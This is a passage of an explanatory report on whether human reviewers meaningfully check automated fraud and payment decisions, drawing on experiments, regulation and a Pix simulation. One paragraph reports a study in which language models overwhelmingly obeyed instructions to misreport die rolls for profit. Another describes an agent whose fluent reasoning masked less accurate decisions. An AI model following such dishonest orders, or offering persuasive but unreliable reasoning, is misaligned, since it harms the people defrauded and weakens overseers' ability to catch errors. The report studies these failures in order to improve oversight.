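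Starling had not tested the setting, and no one received regular figures on the number of alerts. For the last seven months the software produced no sanctions alerts about individual customers, and nobody noticed until risk control staff reviewed the system. At least one person on the list had opened an account. A group of clerks with the full list would have been unlikely to skip the same 3,049 names for five years, although people can also share a mistaken belief, as three did in the Revlon payment.

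Software also made part of the repair quick, but checking old payments for what earlier screening had missed took more than a year. Starling corrected and tested the setting within 11 days of discovering the fault, then rescreened 3.5 million customers in two weeks, which produced about 48,000 alerts for people to review. A separate recheck of nearly four million old payments, which Starling had screened with an unsuitable tool, generated 795,712 alerts and lasted from May 2023 to September 2024.

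### What a person could ask, or refuse to do

In the retailer experiment, when Amarasinghe and colleagues showed analysts the fraud score, the analysts wrongly rejected fewer legitimate purchases, but their share of fraud caught hardly moved, from 48.6% to 49.3%. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the model was picking up the same signals as the analysts. If so, a bank loses little when it removes a person who only reads the screen. It loses more when it removes someone who might ring the customer and learn that a supposed police officer told her to move her savings. The data for such a payment may look normal, because the customer makes it herself on her usual phone. On the other hand, Brazilian banks look up fraud markers from many institutions before a Pix transfer, and no clerk could gather these by telephone in time.

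A clerk can also refuse an improper order. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) studied refusal with a game in which players earned more by reporting a higher die roll than the real one. Some players wrote instructions for an agent, either another person or a language model, to report for them. When the instructions asked for cheating on every roll, about half of the human agents refused, even though the researchers paid them to comply. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, overwhelmingly obeyed. Explicit prohibitions reduced the cheating but usually did not end it.

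Another result from the same work may be closer to how managers direct fraud software. About 95% of people were honest when they reported their own die rolls. When they instead set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" and let a machine do the reporting, only about 15% chose full accuracy. Similarly, a manager who sets a target for fraud losses never has to tell anyone to freeze a particular pensioner's account. This may make bank managers more careless, but that is conjecture. The players had only cents at stake. The models are also old now, and newer ones may refuse more often, but a conventional fraud model will apply whatever threshold it is given.

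### The same model at several banks

A customer whom one bank wrongly turns away can try another, but this helps only if the second bank judges her differently. Suppose three banks each reject 2% of honest applicants. If their errors are independent, all three will reject only 8 honest applicants in a million (0.02 × 0.02 × 0.02), compared with 20,000 if the banks share a model and a threshold.

Real models fall somewhere between these extremes. In tests on standard datasets, *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, 2022) found that when decision-makers shared training data, the same people were more likely to get a bad result from all of them. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed mathematically that a group can make worse decisions overall when everyone adopts the same algorithm, even if that algorithm is the most accurate choice for each member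 alone.

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) think the worry about exclusion is overstated. Their main example is hiring, where the number of jobs is fixed, so a shared algorithm may change who ends up without a job but not how many people do. They accept that the result is different if everyone above a fixed score gets in, because more people then pass when the algorithms vary. Banks are closer to this exception because they have no fixed number of accounts to open or payments to approve, so the argument applies less well to fraud checks than to hiring.

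Variety also helps thieves, because a thief who can try three banks with different models only has to get past the most lenient one. If the banks share a model, the thief might fail at all three, but a trick that works at one will work at the others, possibly on the same afternoon. Which risk is greater depends on how quickly banks notice and correct a shared weakness. None of this research looked at bank fraud models, so the harm from sharing them is plausible but unmeasured. Adrian and colleagues also report that authorities have few standard measures of how far banks depend on the same technology providers.

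### Staff who no longer practise

People may also get worse at decisions they no longer make. The little direct evidence comes from medicine. A 2026 review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, identified one study that measured how well doctors performed without AI after they had become used to it. It covered 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres who examined patients' bowels for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations in the three months before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% of those they did without AI in the three months after. The study was not randomised, so a change in the patients or the season could explain some of the fall.

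Bank analysts may lose skill in the same way, but this is conjecture. Citigroup's $81 trillion credit is consistent with it, since the employees were using a backup screen they hardly knew, but they may never have been good at using that screen. At the retailer in the fraud experiments, software approved 82% of transactions and rejected 3% without human review, so analysts saw mostly doubtful cases. New bank staff may also train only on doubtful cases, which would give them little practice at recognising ordinary payments. They would then have to learn quickly if the software failed.

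## When a human reviewer is a real check

When a bank holds a payment, or investigates an account after the money has moved, a person has time to review the decision. That review may still protect nobody, because the reviewer can approve every case the software sends her without catching any of its mistakes. The bank's records will look much the same as if she had studied each case.

### In, on and over the loop

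Take again the customer who sends €2,000 to an account she has never paid before, and suppose her payment gets a doubtful fraud score.

With a human in the loop, the transfer waits until an analyst releases or refuses it, even if the analyst is away.

With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. The software releases the transfer, and an analyst sees it on a screen with thousands of others. She can't stop a payment that settles within ten seconds, but she may notice that 40 customers have paid the same new account in an hour and block any more payments to it.

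With a human over the loop, people set the rules and review overall results, but nobody looks at this transfer. A month later, the fraud manager finds that 3% of first payments with similar scores were fraudulent and lowers the threshold.

An analyst in the loop can save this customer's €2,000. An analyst on the loop can protect the people who would have paid the same account that afternoon, and a manager over the loop can protect next month's potential victims. If the person does nothing, the payment stays on hold in the first arrangement, but the software's decision stands in the other two.

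The terms are not equally settled. Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, in interim guidance on AI agents, distinguishes humans in, on and "out of" the loop, where the last means that a system operates without human review. A bank whose staff set thresholds but look at no individual payment would probably fall into that last group, along with a bank whose staff never look at the results at all. The term "over the loop" is useful because it distinguishes the first bank from the second.

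### What an approver needs

Suppose a bank sends every flagged transfer to a manager whose screen shows a reference number, a fraud score and an "approve" button. She has two seconds for each, so she could clear the 10,900 daily alerts of the very large bank in the earlier example in about six hours. She is in the loop in the strictest sense, because no flagged transfer moves without her. But she knows nothing about the transfer that the software doesn't, and she can't find out anything in two seconds, so she catches no more mistakes than a program that pressed the button would. Like any checker who approves cases unread, she still leaves a record and gets in a dishonest colleague's way.

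To catch the model's mistakes, a human reviewer needs enough time, competence, a manageable workload, relevant information that the model lacks, and authority to overrule it without penalty.

Extra time helps a reviewer little without information. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, ties error detection to whether the errors are detectable, whether the overseer can identify them, and whether the available interventions work. For example, when a thief has talked a customer into paying, a phone call may help more than extra time at the screen.

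Seeing a fraud score can make reviewers less likely to seek information that the model doesn't have, such as by calling the customer. In Amarasinghe and colleagues' experiment at an online retailer, analysts who saw only the transaction data passed 5.9% of cases to a senior colleague, who might contact the customer. When they also saw the score, they passed on 2.2%.

Banks shouldn't assume that human reviewers are competent either. *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection* (2026) reports an experiment on investment advice in which human advisers endorsed 13–14% of high-risk fraudulent investments, while AI models endorsed almost none. The advisers also withheld warnings in 16–26% of the high-risk cases. They did this about as often with neutral clients as with clients eager to invest, so client pressure does not seem to explain it.

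Authority means that the reviewer can release or stop the payment herself, without asking a superior who may not answer in time. She can still be penalized in subtle ways for using it. If she releases a flagged payment that turns out to be fraud, her manager can see that she overruled the model, but few people will ask why if she follows the model and blocks an honest customer. Following the model may therefore be safer for her even when she thinks it is wrong. An hourly case target would also discourage her from disagreeing if she has to write a justification each time. These arguments are based on incentives, which none of the experiments below measured.

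Workload depends partly on what reviewers think the job is. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) reports on workshops in which people oversaw an AI system that graded students' tests. Most started by grading every test themselves and comparing the marks, which is an independent check but saves no work. They later proposed looking only at tests where they expected the AI to do worse, such as those with full marks or none. Banks do something similar when they send analysts only the payments the model is unsure about, but then nobody reviews the payments it wrongly scores with high confidence.

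### Why a low override rate is ambiguous

The override rate, the share of the system's recommendations that reviewers change, is the easiest measure for a bank to count. Suppose reviewers at two banks each see 10,000 recommendations in a month and change 20, a rate of 0.2%. The model made 25 mistakes at one bank and 500 at the other, and reviewers corrected 20 at each. A low override rate can therefore result from either an excellent model or a passive review team.

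In general,

override rate = *e* × *c* + (1 − *e*) × *s*,

where *e* is the share of recommendations that are wrong, *c* is the share of wrong ones that reviewers correct, and *s* is the share of right ones that reviewers spoil. (In the example, *s* is zero.) The bank knows only the total, which many combinations of the three could produce. A high rate is no easier to read, since it could come from reviewers who correct a bad model or from reviewers who spoil the work of a good one.

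A bank can tell these explanations apart by planting test cases to which it already knows the right answer and has deliberately attached a wrong recommendation. If each bank adds 50 of these to the queue, reviewers at the first bank should catch about 40 and reviewers at the second about two. Each bank can use its result to estimate *c*. It can estimate *s* from cases with known answers and correct recommendations, and then work out *e* from the override rate.

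Fifty cases give only a rough estimate, since a team that catches 40 of them could plausibly have a true catch rate anywhere from 67% to 89%. A reviewer who catches none of 20 could still have a true rate as high as 14%. The planted errors also need to resemble the model's real ones, and reviewers mustn't recognise them, or they will be careful only when tested. Planting too many may make reviewers more suspicious than usual. A planted recommendation should never affect the outcome for a real customer.

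### A trial with planted mistakes

The best experiment of this kind comes from computer security. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, tested an AI agent that sorts emails that employees have reported as suspicious. Bono works for Microsoft, which sells the agent. The subjects were 167 professional security analysts from outside the company. The agent had correctly judged all 93 real emails in the original set, 11 of which were malicious. To see what analysts would do when the agent was wrong, Bono switched some of its verdicts and attached plausible reasons for the false ones.

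Each analyst judged 25 emails. For two of them the agent's verdict was wrong: one malicious email carried the verdict "not malicious", and one harmless email carried the verdict "malicious". Chance decided which analysts saw the verdicts. Fifty-six saw them along with the reasons, and 52 worked without AI. (Another 59 saw no verdicts but worked through a queue that the agent had sorted.)

Analysts without AI missed 17% of the malicious emails that the agent had supposedly passed as harmless, while analysts who saw the false verdict missed 46%. This looks like automation bias, and it happened even though Bono had told the second group that about 5% of the agent's "not malicious" verdicts were wrong.

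The opposite mistake, a false "malicious" verdict, had no clear effect. Analysts who saw one agreed with it 54% of the time, while analysts without AI called the same kind of email malicious 48% of the time. Bono concludes that analysts don't accept the agent's alarms without checking them. But the trial was too small to show this. Each analyst saw only one false alarm, and by a rough calculation the true effect could be anywhere from a 13-point decrease to a 25-point increase.

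Some of the analysts' trust in the agent was sensible. Without AI, they wrongly called 35% of harmless emails malicious. When they saw a correct "not malicious" verdict, they did so only 14% of the time. Applying these rates to 100 emails that the agent has passed, of which five are really malicious, gives:

| Who reviews the 100 emails | Malicious emails missed | Harmless emails wrongly flagged |
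|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 5 | 0 |
| Analysts who see the agent's verdict | 2.3 | 13.3 |
| Analysts who work without AI | 0.9 | 33.3 |

Reviewers who see the verdict are a real check, but they raise 13.3 false alarms while catching 2.7 malicious emails. Their review is worthwhile only if a missed email does more harm than about five false alarms, before counting the analysts' time. If they can't see the verdict, they catch about 1.4 more malicious emails but raise 20 more false alarms, which is worthwhile only if a missed email does about 14 times as much harm as a false alarm.

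Bono recommends that analysts stop reviewing emails the agent has passed, because they mostly agree with the agent. The product already works this way. That may be right for a company that receives mostly nuisance emails. But in a bank, one stolen password can let an intruder into the payment system, which surely does more harm than five false alarms, so the same figures support keeping the review.

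### Explanations raise confidence more than accuracy

If reviewers accept a score too readily, an obvious remedy is to show them the reasons for it. The usual method in fraud detection is based on Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a model's score among the facts that produced it. Suppose the average payment scores 0.10 and a particular payment scores 0.70. The explanation might attribute +0.35 to the new payee, +0.20 to the amount, +0.10 to the late hour and −0.05 to the customer's familiar phone. These add up to 0.60, the difference between the two scores.

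Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, most of whom work at the fraud-detection software company Feedzai, tested eight versions of this method in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026). Thirty-seven participants reviewed cases from five datasets, including real card payments, and made 3,735 decisions. For each case, they saw a score and, except in a control condition, a chart of the four most influential facts. They marked the case "risk" or "no risk" and rated their confidence.

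None of the eight versions made participants measurably more accurate, but three raised the odds of a higher confidence rating by about 50–60%. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues describe this as a risk of automation bias. That is a fair warning, although greater confidence doesn't prove that people checked less. Only five participants were professional fraud analysts, and the estimates don't rule out modest effects on accuracy in either direction.

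The participants were also much more likely to be wrong where the model was wrong. They may have followed the score, or the same cases may have been hard for both the participants and the model. Either way, their mistakes were not independent of the model's, which makes the two together a weaker check.

Earlier experiments at the online retailer show how much such results depend on the set-up. Jesus and colleagues gave three fraud analysts doubtful transactions, half of them fraudulent. The analysts were right 62% of the time with the data alone, but only 51% of the time, about chance, when they also saw the fraud score. Adding explanations raised their accuracy to 57–60%. This suggested that scores mislead people and that explanations partly correct the problem.

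Amarasinghe and colleagues then repeated the experiment with the same three analysts. They restored the real share of fraud among doubtful cases, 15%, and let analysts pass cases to a senior colleague. Accuracy rose from 77% to 82% when the analysts saw the score, and explanations added no measurable improvement. An analyst who approved every case would have had a higher accuracy, 85%, while catching no fraud.

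Amarasinghe and colleagues measured the revenue lost to wrong decisions as a share of what perfect decisions would have earned. The loss was 9.5% with the data alone, 8.9% with the score and 9.7–11.6% with explanations, but these differences could be due to chance. Analysts were slower but more confident with explanations, saying they were certain in 27–36% of cases, compared with 24% with the score alone. When the explanations listed irrelevant facts, such as the last two digits of an internet address, analysts rated them as poor but made decisions about as well.

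AI agents that write out their reasoning may make it harder for human reviewers to catch errors. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) describes an agent that investigated simulated fraud cases and could depart from an ordinary model's result. The agent gave coherent reasons, but its decisions were less accurate overall than the model's. No human reviewers took part, so we don't know how many would have believed the agent, but an analyst who judges a case by how well it reads would have had no sign that a decision was wrong.

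People who check agents' work in other fields have similar trouble. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) redesigned the display of an agent's steps to spell out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but they weren't meaningfully more accurate. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants ran tests and inspected results, but often didn't run the one test that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although their success in finding defects varied widely. A bank therefore can't treat its analysts' confidence, or the number of screens they open, as proof that they are checking.

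### Green's argument against oversight rules

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) surveys 41 such policies and argues that they can do harm. The policies assume that people can recognise and correct an algorithm's mistakes. Green argues from experimental research that people mostly can't, because they defer to bad advice and are often wrong when they overrule the algorithm.

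If so, an oversight rule does not reduce the danger. Green also claims that the rule makes matters worse by making a flawed system look respectable. An agency can answer criticism of the algorithm by saying that a person makes the final decision. When something goes wrong, the blame falls on that person, who had no realistic chance of preventing it, instead of on those who built or bought the system. The manager with two seconds per transfer would be in this position.

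Before an institution adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to show that the algorithm suits the decision and to produce evidence that people can provide the oversight it plans to rely on. The public or its representatives would then review and approve the plan. A private bank has no such democratic procedure, and the nearest substitutes are its board and its banking supervisor.

Experiments only partly support the common view that failures of human review come from bad design rather than a fixed human limit. *Keeping an Eye on AI* takes this view, and says an organisation has to build effective oversight from people, tools and procedures together. The remedies researchers have tested most are better explanations and displays, which made people quicker or more confident but did not reliably improve their decisions.

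Changing which cases people review looks more promising. Bono calculates that analysts who reviewed only the emails the agent had flagged would find 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as analysts without AI, or about three times as many if the agent were less accurate and malicious emails more common. Roughly four-fifths of the gain came from the choice of cases rather than the agent's verdicts and reasons. However, this is a gain in efficiency, and it depends on the agent not clearing too many malicious emails, because nobody reviews the emails it clears.

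Giving reviewers different evidence may also help. *How Analysts Use AI in High-Stakes Crime Linkage* (2026) reports that crime analysts often cross-checked the AI's suggestions with their traditional methods for comparing offenders' behaviour. This finding doesn't show whether they reached better answers, but it fits the case of Citigroup's $81 trillion credit, which an employee discovered by looking at different evidence.

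Green is right that a bank shouldn't assume its reviewers can do the job. But reviewers can catch some threats, since Bono's analysts caught just over half of the planted malicious emails despite the false verdicts. Banks can also find out how well their reviewers perform more easily than many government agencies can. A judge may never know whether a prisoner she kept in custody would have offended again. A bank usually hears from the customer when it has released a fraudulent payment, though it learns less about the payments it blocks.

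Both sides lack evidence from everyday work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most research on oversight is either conceptual or based on controlled studies of artificial checking tasks. Green's claim about blame is plausible, but none of these experiments tested it.

### What the EU and Singapore ask for

The European Union's AI Act relies on the kind of rule that Green criticises. Article 14 requires providers (the companies that develop AI systems) to design systems that the Act classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them in use. As *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) summarises it, overseers should be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of their own automation bias, override the output or decide not to use it, and interrupt the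 system, for example with a stop button. According to the summary in the European Commission's *Article 14*, oversight measures should be proportional to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

A separate article requires the organisation that uses the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These rules explicitly cover two of the six conditions for a real check. They don't specify how much time a reviewer should have or how many cases, and they don't protect a reviewer from blame for overruling the system. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features, Article 14 generally also requires two competent people to confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it, much like a bank's maker-checker rule.

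The AI Act requires providers to make overseers aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that placing this duty on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. They also expect the requirement to be hard to enforce. Bono's trial gives another reason to doubt it, because the analysts knew how often the agent was wrong and still missed nearly half of the planted malicious emails.

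Most fraud models fall outside these rules. Annex III of the AI Act lists AI that evaluates people's creditworthiness as high-risk, but makes an exception for systems used to detect financial fraud. A model that only detects money laundering should fall outside the credit category even without the exception, because it doesn't evaluate creditworthiness. If a bank used its fraud score to help decide who gets a loan, the exception probably wouldn't cover that use. Data protection law also restricts some automated decisions, whether or not the AI Act classes the system as high-risk.

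The duties don't yet apply even to credit models. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. A European bank that wants real human checks on its fraud decisions will therefore have to design them without much help from Article 14.

Singapore has no such gap for fraud. On 7 October 2026, its central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), issued AI risk guidelines for all financial institutions, covering all AI technologies, as reported in Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026). The guidelines set out what supervisors expect and let firms adapt their approach to their own risks. A bank stays accountable for AI that another company developed or runs for it, according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable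 for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026).

Fintech News Singapore reported that the November 2025 draft listed human oversight among the controls a firm should apply over an AI system's life cycle, in proportion to how much the risks matter. According to Digital Policy Alert, the final version's parts on senior oversight and risk management systems take effect on 7 October 2027, and its life-cycle controls on 7 October 2028. If the final text keeps human oversight among the life-cycle controls, banks in Singapore have until October 2028 to put it in place. Tan (2026) reports in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector* that MAS also plans to ask the industry in 2027 what further guidance on AI agents would be useful. MAS has already worked with firms on a voluntary framework for approving and recording agents' actions.

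## Holding payments long enough for a person to look

A fraud analyst can't review an instant payment in ten seconds, but her bank may be able to hold suspicious payments until she can review them. During a hold, the money stays at the customer's bank, so the analyst has time to call the customer, and the customer can still change his mind.

A hold lets a person review a payment before it goes through only if someone reaches a decision before the hold ends. Otherwise, the payment system's rules determine what happens to the payment, and so who bears the consequences when a bank has too few analysts.

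### When nobody decides in time

Zeimarani and colleagues explain that a held Pix transfer settles after 30 minutes (60 at night) unless someone refuses it. An analyst at a Brazilian bank therefore has only that long to review the transfer and stop it. If she is too busy with other cases, the hold only delays the payment.

The opposite default would be to refuse the payment when the hold expires. Which default is better depends on the share of held payments that are fraudulent. In the earlier example of a R$2,000 transfer, stopping an honest customer does R$90 of harm. If nobody has reviewed the transfer, refusing it therefore costs less on average than releasing it when the probability of fraud is above 90 ÷ 2,090, or about 4.3%.

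In simulations by Zeimarani and colleagues, about 6.3% of the payments that a good fraud model held for review came from victims, so by this calculation refusing the held payments would have been slightly cheaper than releasing them. With a much weaker model, the share was 0.8%, and releasing them would have been far cheaper. But the R$90 is an assumption, and a customer who misses a rent payment may lose much more.

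Releasing a payment when its hold expires protects honest customers if a bank holds more payments than it can review. It also gives thieves a reason to strike when the queue is longest, or to lengthen it with decoy payments. Euro instant payments have the opposite default, though it applies to a missing confirmation rather than an unfinished review. The European Union regulation requires the payer's bank to restore the payer's account immediately if it has no confirmation within ten seconds that the money arrived.

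### Why recovering the money later is a weak substitute

Brazil also has a procedure for getting stolen money back, the *Mecanismo Especial de Devolução* (MED), or special return mechanism. The victim has 80 days to complain. The victim's bank then reports the fraud to the receiving bank, which blocks whatever is left in the account and returns it after examining the case.

Usually little money is left to return. In 2025, the MED returned 8.96% of the value in the cases that banks accepted, according to the central bank data that Zeimarani and colleagues used. Banks returned nothing on 52.3% of the value because the account was empty, and another 29.8% was still missing after a partial return. Banks accepted fewer than one in five of the transfers that customers contested, so the share of all contested money returned was probably even lower. Banco Central do Brasil's 2025 presentation *Aprimoramentos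 no Mecanismo Especial de Devolução* acknowledges that the mechanism has had limited effectiveness and that banks could block money only in the first account to receive it.

Thieves empty that first account quickly. In the Brazilian case described earlier, the first mules forwarded the money within two to four minutes. The notice from one bank to the other alone takes one to three minutes, and it can't go out until the victim has realised what happened. Working from the central bank's complaint statistics, Zeimarani and colleagues assume that about a third of victims typically take 20 minutes to act and the rest typically take five days, so even the faster victims usually act too late.

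New rules that Brazil phased in up to May 2026 speed up the banks' part. Customers can complain in their banking app, the receiving bank must block the money as soon as it gets the notice, and banks trace money forwarded from the first account to others. The recovery rate rose to 14.2% between February and April 2026, before the tracing rules took full effect. However, banks also accepted fewer and larger cases in those months, which may explain part of the rise. Zeimarani and colleagues project that tracing could raise the rate to about 24%, but they had to assume how many accounts thieves use in a chain, and the figure depends on that number.

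The receiving bank can also block incoming money for up to 72 hours if it suspects fraud, according to Banco Central do Brasil's *Guia de implementação dos procedimentos de devolução no Pix*. This precautionary block works better because it doesn't depend on a complaint. Banco Central do Brasil's *Forum Pix* (2025) reports that the central bank has extended it from individuals' accounts to all accounts, including companies'. When Zeimarani and colleagues simulated Pix under the 2025 rules with no checks by the paying bank, precautionary blocks saved 15.0% of victims' money, the MED recovered 6.5%, and thieves kept the other 78.5%.

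### A simulation of holds, analysts and thieves

No bank has published a trial of different hold rules on real customers. The most detailed substitute is PixSim, a simulator built by Zeimarani and colleagues, in which 1.08 million imaginary accounts make about 36 million transfers in 30 days. About one transfer in 18,000 is fraudulent, which matches the rate of accepted MED cases in 2025. A fraud model is trained on the first ten days and tested on the remaining 20, during which simulated thieves try to take about R$3.25 million.

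In 63% of the simulated frauds, a thief deceives the customer into paying, and in 21% the thief takes over the account. The rest involve false refund requests or swapped QR codes. This mix is an assumption, since no public figures exist. The stolen money then passes through rings of mules modelled on the case from the central bank's training material.

To make the simulation realistic, Zeimarani and colleagues adjusted four unknown quantities, including the share of accounts that belong to active mules, until each reproduced a published statistic for 2025. They then fixed those values and ran the simulation at full size. It recovered 9.6% of contested value through the MED, close to the real 9.0%. It was less accurate for February to April 2026, when it recovered 11.4% compared with the real 14.2%. To their credit, they reported the miss and did not adjust the model to fit.

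This calibration mostly tests what happens to money after a theft and does not cover the simulated analysts. They take the oldest case first, and their speed and accuracy are the assumptions given earlier: they spend a median of six minutes on each case, and refuse 55% of payments in which a thief has deceived the customer and 3% of legitimate ones. The assumed refusal rate for account takeovers is 85%.

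Zeimarani and colleagues compared four main policies:

- **No intervention.** Every payment settles at once.
- **Capped alerts.** The bank holds payments that score above a threshold, up to a maximum number per hour.
- **Fixed thresholds with blocking.** The bank holds payments above one threshold, and software refuses those above a second, higher one without review.
- **Queue-aware alerts.** The threshold for holding a payment rises as the queue of unreviewed cases grows. Software never refuses a payment by itself.

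They ran all four on the same 20 simulated worlds, first with six analysts and then with three. The table shows where the victims' money ended up, averaged over those worlds.

| Analysts | Policy | Stopped before leaving the victim's bank | Stopped when a mule tried to forward it | Returned by the MED or a precautionary block | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any number | No intervention | 0% | 0% | 21.5% | 78.5% |
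| Six | Capped alerts | 32.4% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 40.8% |
| Six | Fixed thresholds with blocking | 56.5% | 23.0% | 8.5% | 12.1% |
| Six | Queue-aware alerts | 51.6% | 16.3% | 10.0% | 22.1% |
| Three | Capped alerts | 22.2% | 8.4% | 16.8% | 52.7% |
| Three | Fixed thresholds with blocking | 24.4% | 27.4% | 16.3% | 32.0% |
| Three | Queue-aware alerts | 40.2% | 16.1% | 12.3% | 31.4% |

With six analysts, fixed thresholds with blocking did best, because software refused the most suspicious payments without using the analysts' time. It beat queue-aware alerts by 10 percentage points (95% confidence interval 9.1 to 11.0). With three analysts, queue-aware alerts were ahead by 0.6 points, a difference that could easily be chance.

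Despite that near-tie, the choice of policy would matter to a single bank. With three analysts, the queue-aware policy stopped 40.2% of the money before it left the victim's bank, compared with 24.4% for fixed thresholds. Fixed thresholds caught up only when mules tried to forward the money, which was possible because every bank in the simulation followed the same policy. If only one bank adopted fixed thresholds, it couldn't count on other banks to stop the mules.

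In a first run with four analysts, queue-aware alerts appeared to be 4.6 points ahead. Zeimarani and colleagues decided what result would confirm this lead before testing ten other simulated worlds. The lead shrank to 1.7 points in those tests, which again could be chance. The simulation therefore shows that the better policy depends on staffing, but not the team size at which a bank should switch.

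### Review capacity as a queue

About 2% of the alerts from the fixed thresholds expired before anyone decided on them when there were six analysts, compared with 77% when there were three. The staff shortage alone would not explain so large a share, because Zeimarani and colleagues set the volume of alerts to keep five analysts busy, so three should have had time for about three-fifths of them.

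A simpler queue shows what probably went wrong. Suppose one alert arrives every minute and each takes six minutes to review. Six analysts can just keep up, but three can review only 30 of the 60 alerts that arrive each hour. After half an hour, 15 alerts are waiting, and a new one will wait 30 minutes for its turn, which is the full length of a daytime hold on Pix. From then on, if the analysts always take the oldest case, they open each one just before its hold expires and the payment settles while they are still reading, so they stop almost nothing. If they took the newest case first, they would finish about half the alerts in time.

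The queue-aware policy avoids most of this by raising fewer alerts. With three analysts, only 12% of its alerts expired. Payments that the software never holds also settle without review, so the policy doesn't necessarily increase the total amount of reviewing. Its advantage is that a higher threshold drops the least suspicious cases first, whereas an overloaded queue drops cases according to when they arrived.

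A bank can also schedule its analysts' hours to match the pattern of incoming payments. In the simulation, when six analysts' worth of hours was spread evenly over the day, 52% of the fixed policy's alerts expired and victims lost 27.1% of the money. When the same hours followed the payments, with the same model, 2% expired and victims lost 12.1%. Real managers would find this harder than the simulation suggests, because people don't work in whatever fragments of a day demand requires, but a bank that already records when its alerts expire could test a new rota cheaply.

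### When the fraud model is weak

Zeimarani and colleagues made the fraud model worse in steps by adding random noise to its scores. They measured its quality by AUC, which is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen fraud a higher score than a randomly chosen legitimate payment. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. These are the results for fixed thresholds with blocking and six analysts, averaged over three worlds at each level:

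| Model quality (AUC) | Victims' money lost | Legitimate payments refused in 20 days | Fraud losses plus harm from false blocks, as a share of victims' money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.94 | 12.2% | 407 | 13% |
| 0.87 | 31.2% | 796 | 33% |
| 0.82 | 57.4% | 1,954 | 61% |
| 0.70 | 54.9% | 422,800 | 781% |

In the last row, the noise had pushed so many payments up to the maximum score that the threshold for blocking was also at the maximum. Software then refused every payment with that score, which stopped roughly one transfer in 56 nationwide. The harm came to about R$24 million, far more than the thieves were trying to steal. But fraud losses were slightly lower than in the row above, so a manager who watched only those losses would have thought the system was improving.

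The queue-aware policy also failed, in the opposite direction. At an AUC of 0.87, its threshold reached the highest value the designers allowed and couldn't rise further as the queue grew. About 99% of its alerts expired, the payments settled, and victims lost 74.6% of the money, almost as much as with no intervention. If payments had been refused when their alerts expired, the same fault would have caused a surge of false blocks instead.

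With a good model, analysts made most of the false blocks. In the main runs with six analysts, the fixed policy refused an average of 404 legitimate transfers, and analysts made 361 of those refusals. That number follows from the assumed 3% error rate, so it is weak evidence about real analysts, but it shows that customers can still be wrongly refused when a person reviews the case. The surge with the weak model is a reason to require evidence before a bank permits automatic blocks.

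### Why real losses would probably be higher

The 12.1% figure is almost certainly too low for a real bank. Nearly a quarter of the victims' money was saved because all the other banks applied the same policy to the mules' transfers. The simulated mules also do little except receive and forward money, which makes them easier to recognise than mules who also use their accounts for wages and groceries. About 40% of the victims' payments went to accounts that already had a fraud marker, and there is no public data to show whether that share is realistic.

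The fraud figure is also a minimum, because it includes only cases that banks accepted under the MED. When Zeimarani and colleagues multiplied it by five without adding staff, every policy stopped 9–16% of the money before it left the victim's bank, and losses rose to between 37% and 59%.

Nobody has published how good banks' models are at scoring outgoing payments, so it isn't clear which row of the last table is closest to reality. With an AUC of 0.82, the fixed policy reduced losses by about a quarter compared with no intervention. That is a useful reduction, but it leaves losses far above the 12% a bank might have expected.

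### The UK's longer deadline

British law lets banks hold a suspicious payment for days, rather than the minutes allowed under Brazilian rules. *The Payment Services Regulations 2017* (2017) normally require money to reach the payee's bank by the end of the next business day, although most people now expect a transfer to arrive almost at once. *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024) let the payer's bank wait until the end of the fourth business day if it has reasonable grounds to suspect that fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer led to the payment. This extension has applied since 30 October 2024 to sterling payments within the UK that the payer starts.

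Suppose a customer asks his bank on a Monday to send £20,000 to someone claiming to be a builder, in a week without public holidays. The bank has until the end of Tuesday to establish its grounds for suspicion. By then it must also have told the customer about the delay, the reasons for it and anything he needs to do, unless telling him would be unlawful. It can use the extra time only to make enquiries of the customer or others, such as the police. It must end the delay as soon as it has what it needs, and by the end of Friday at the latest.

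The FCA's *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024) requires an objective factual basis for suspicion and treats an unusual payment only as a reason to start asking questions. A high fraud score that reflects only an odd amount would therefore probably not justify the longer delay. It could prompt an analyst to look on Monday or Tuesday, and what she finds might justify waiting until Friday. In effect, the bank has to do some of its review before it can extend the delay.

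Banks asked the FCA what to do if they were still suspicious on the last day but had found no further evidence. The FCA replied that a delay doesn't change the grounds on which a bank may refuse a payment. So the payment doesn't settle automatically as it does on Pix, and the bank has to either send it or refuse it on the usual grounds. The FCA also confirmed that the bank may use the time to try to talk the customer out of paying. Persuading the customer can matter more than refusing the payment, because a customer who still trusts the thief may pay through another bank.

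### The EU's earlier check

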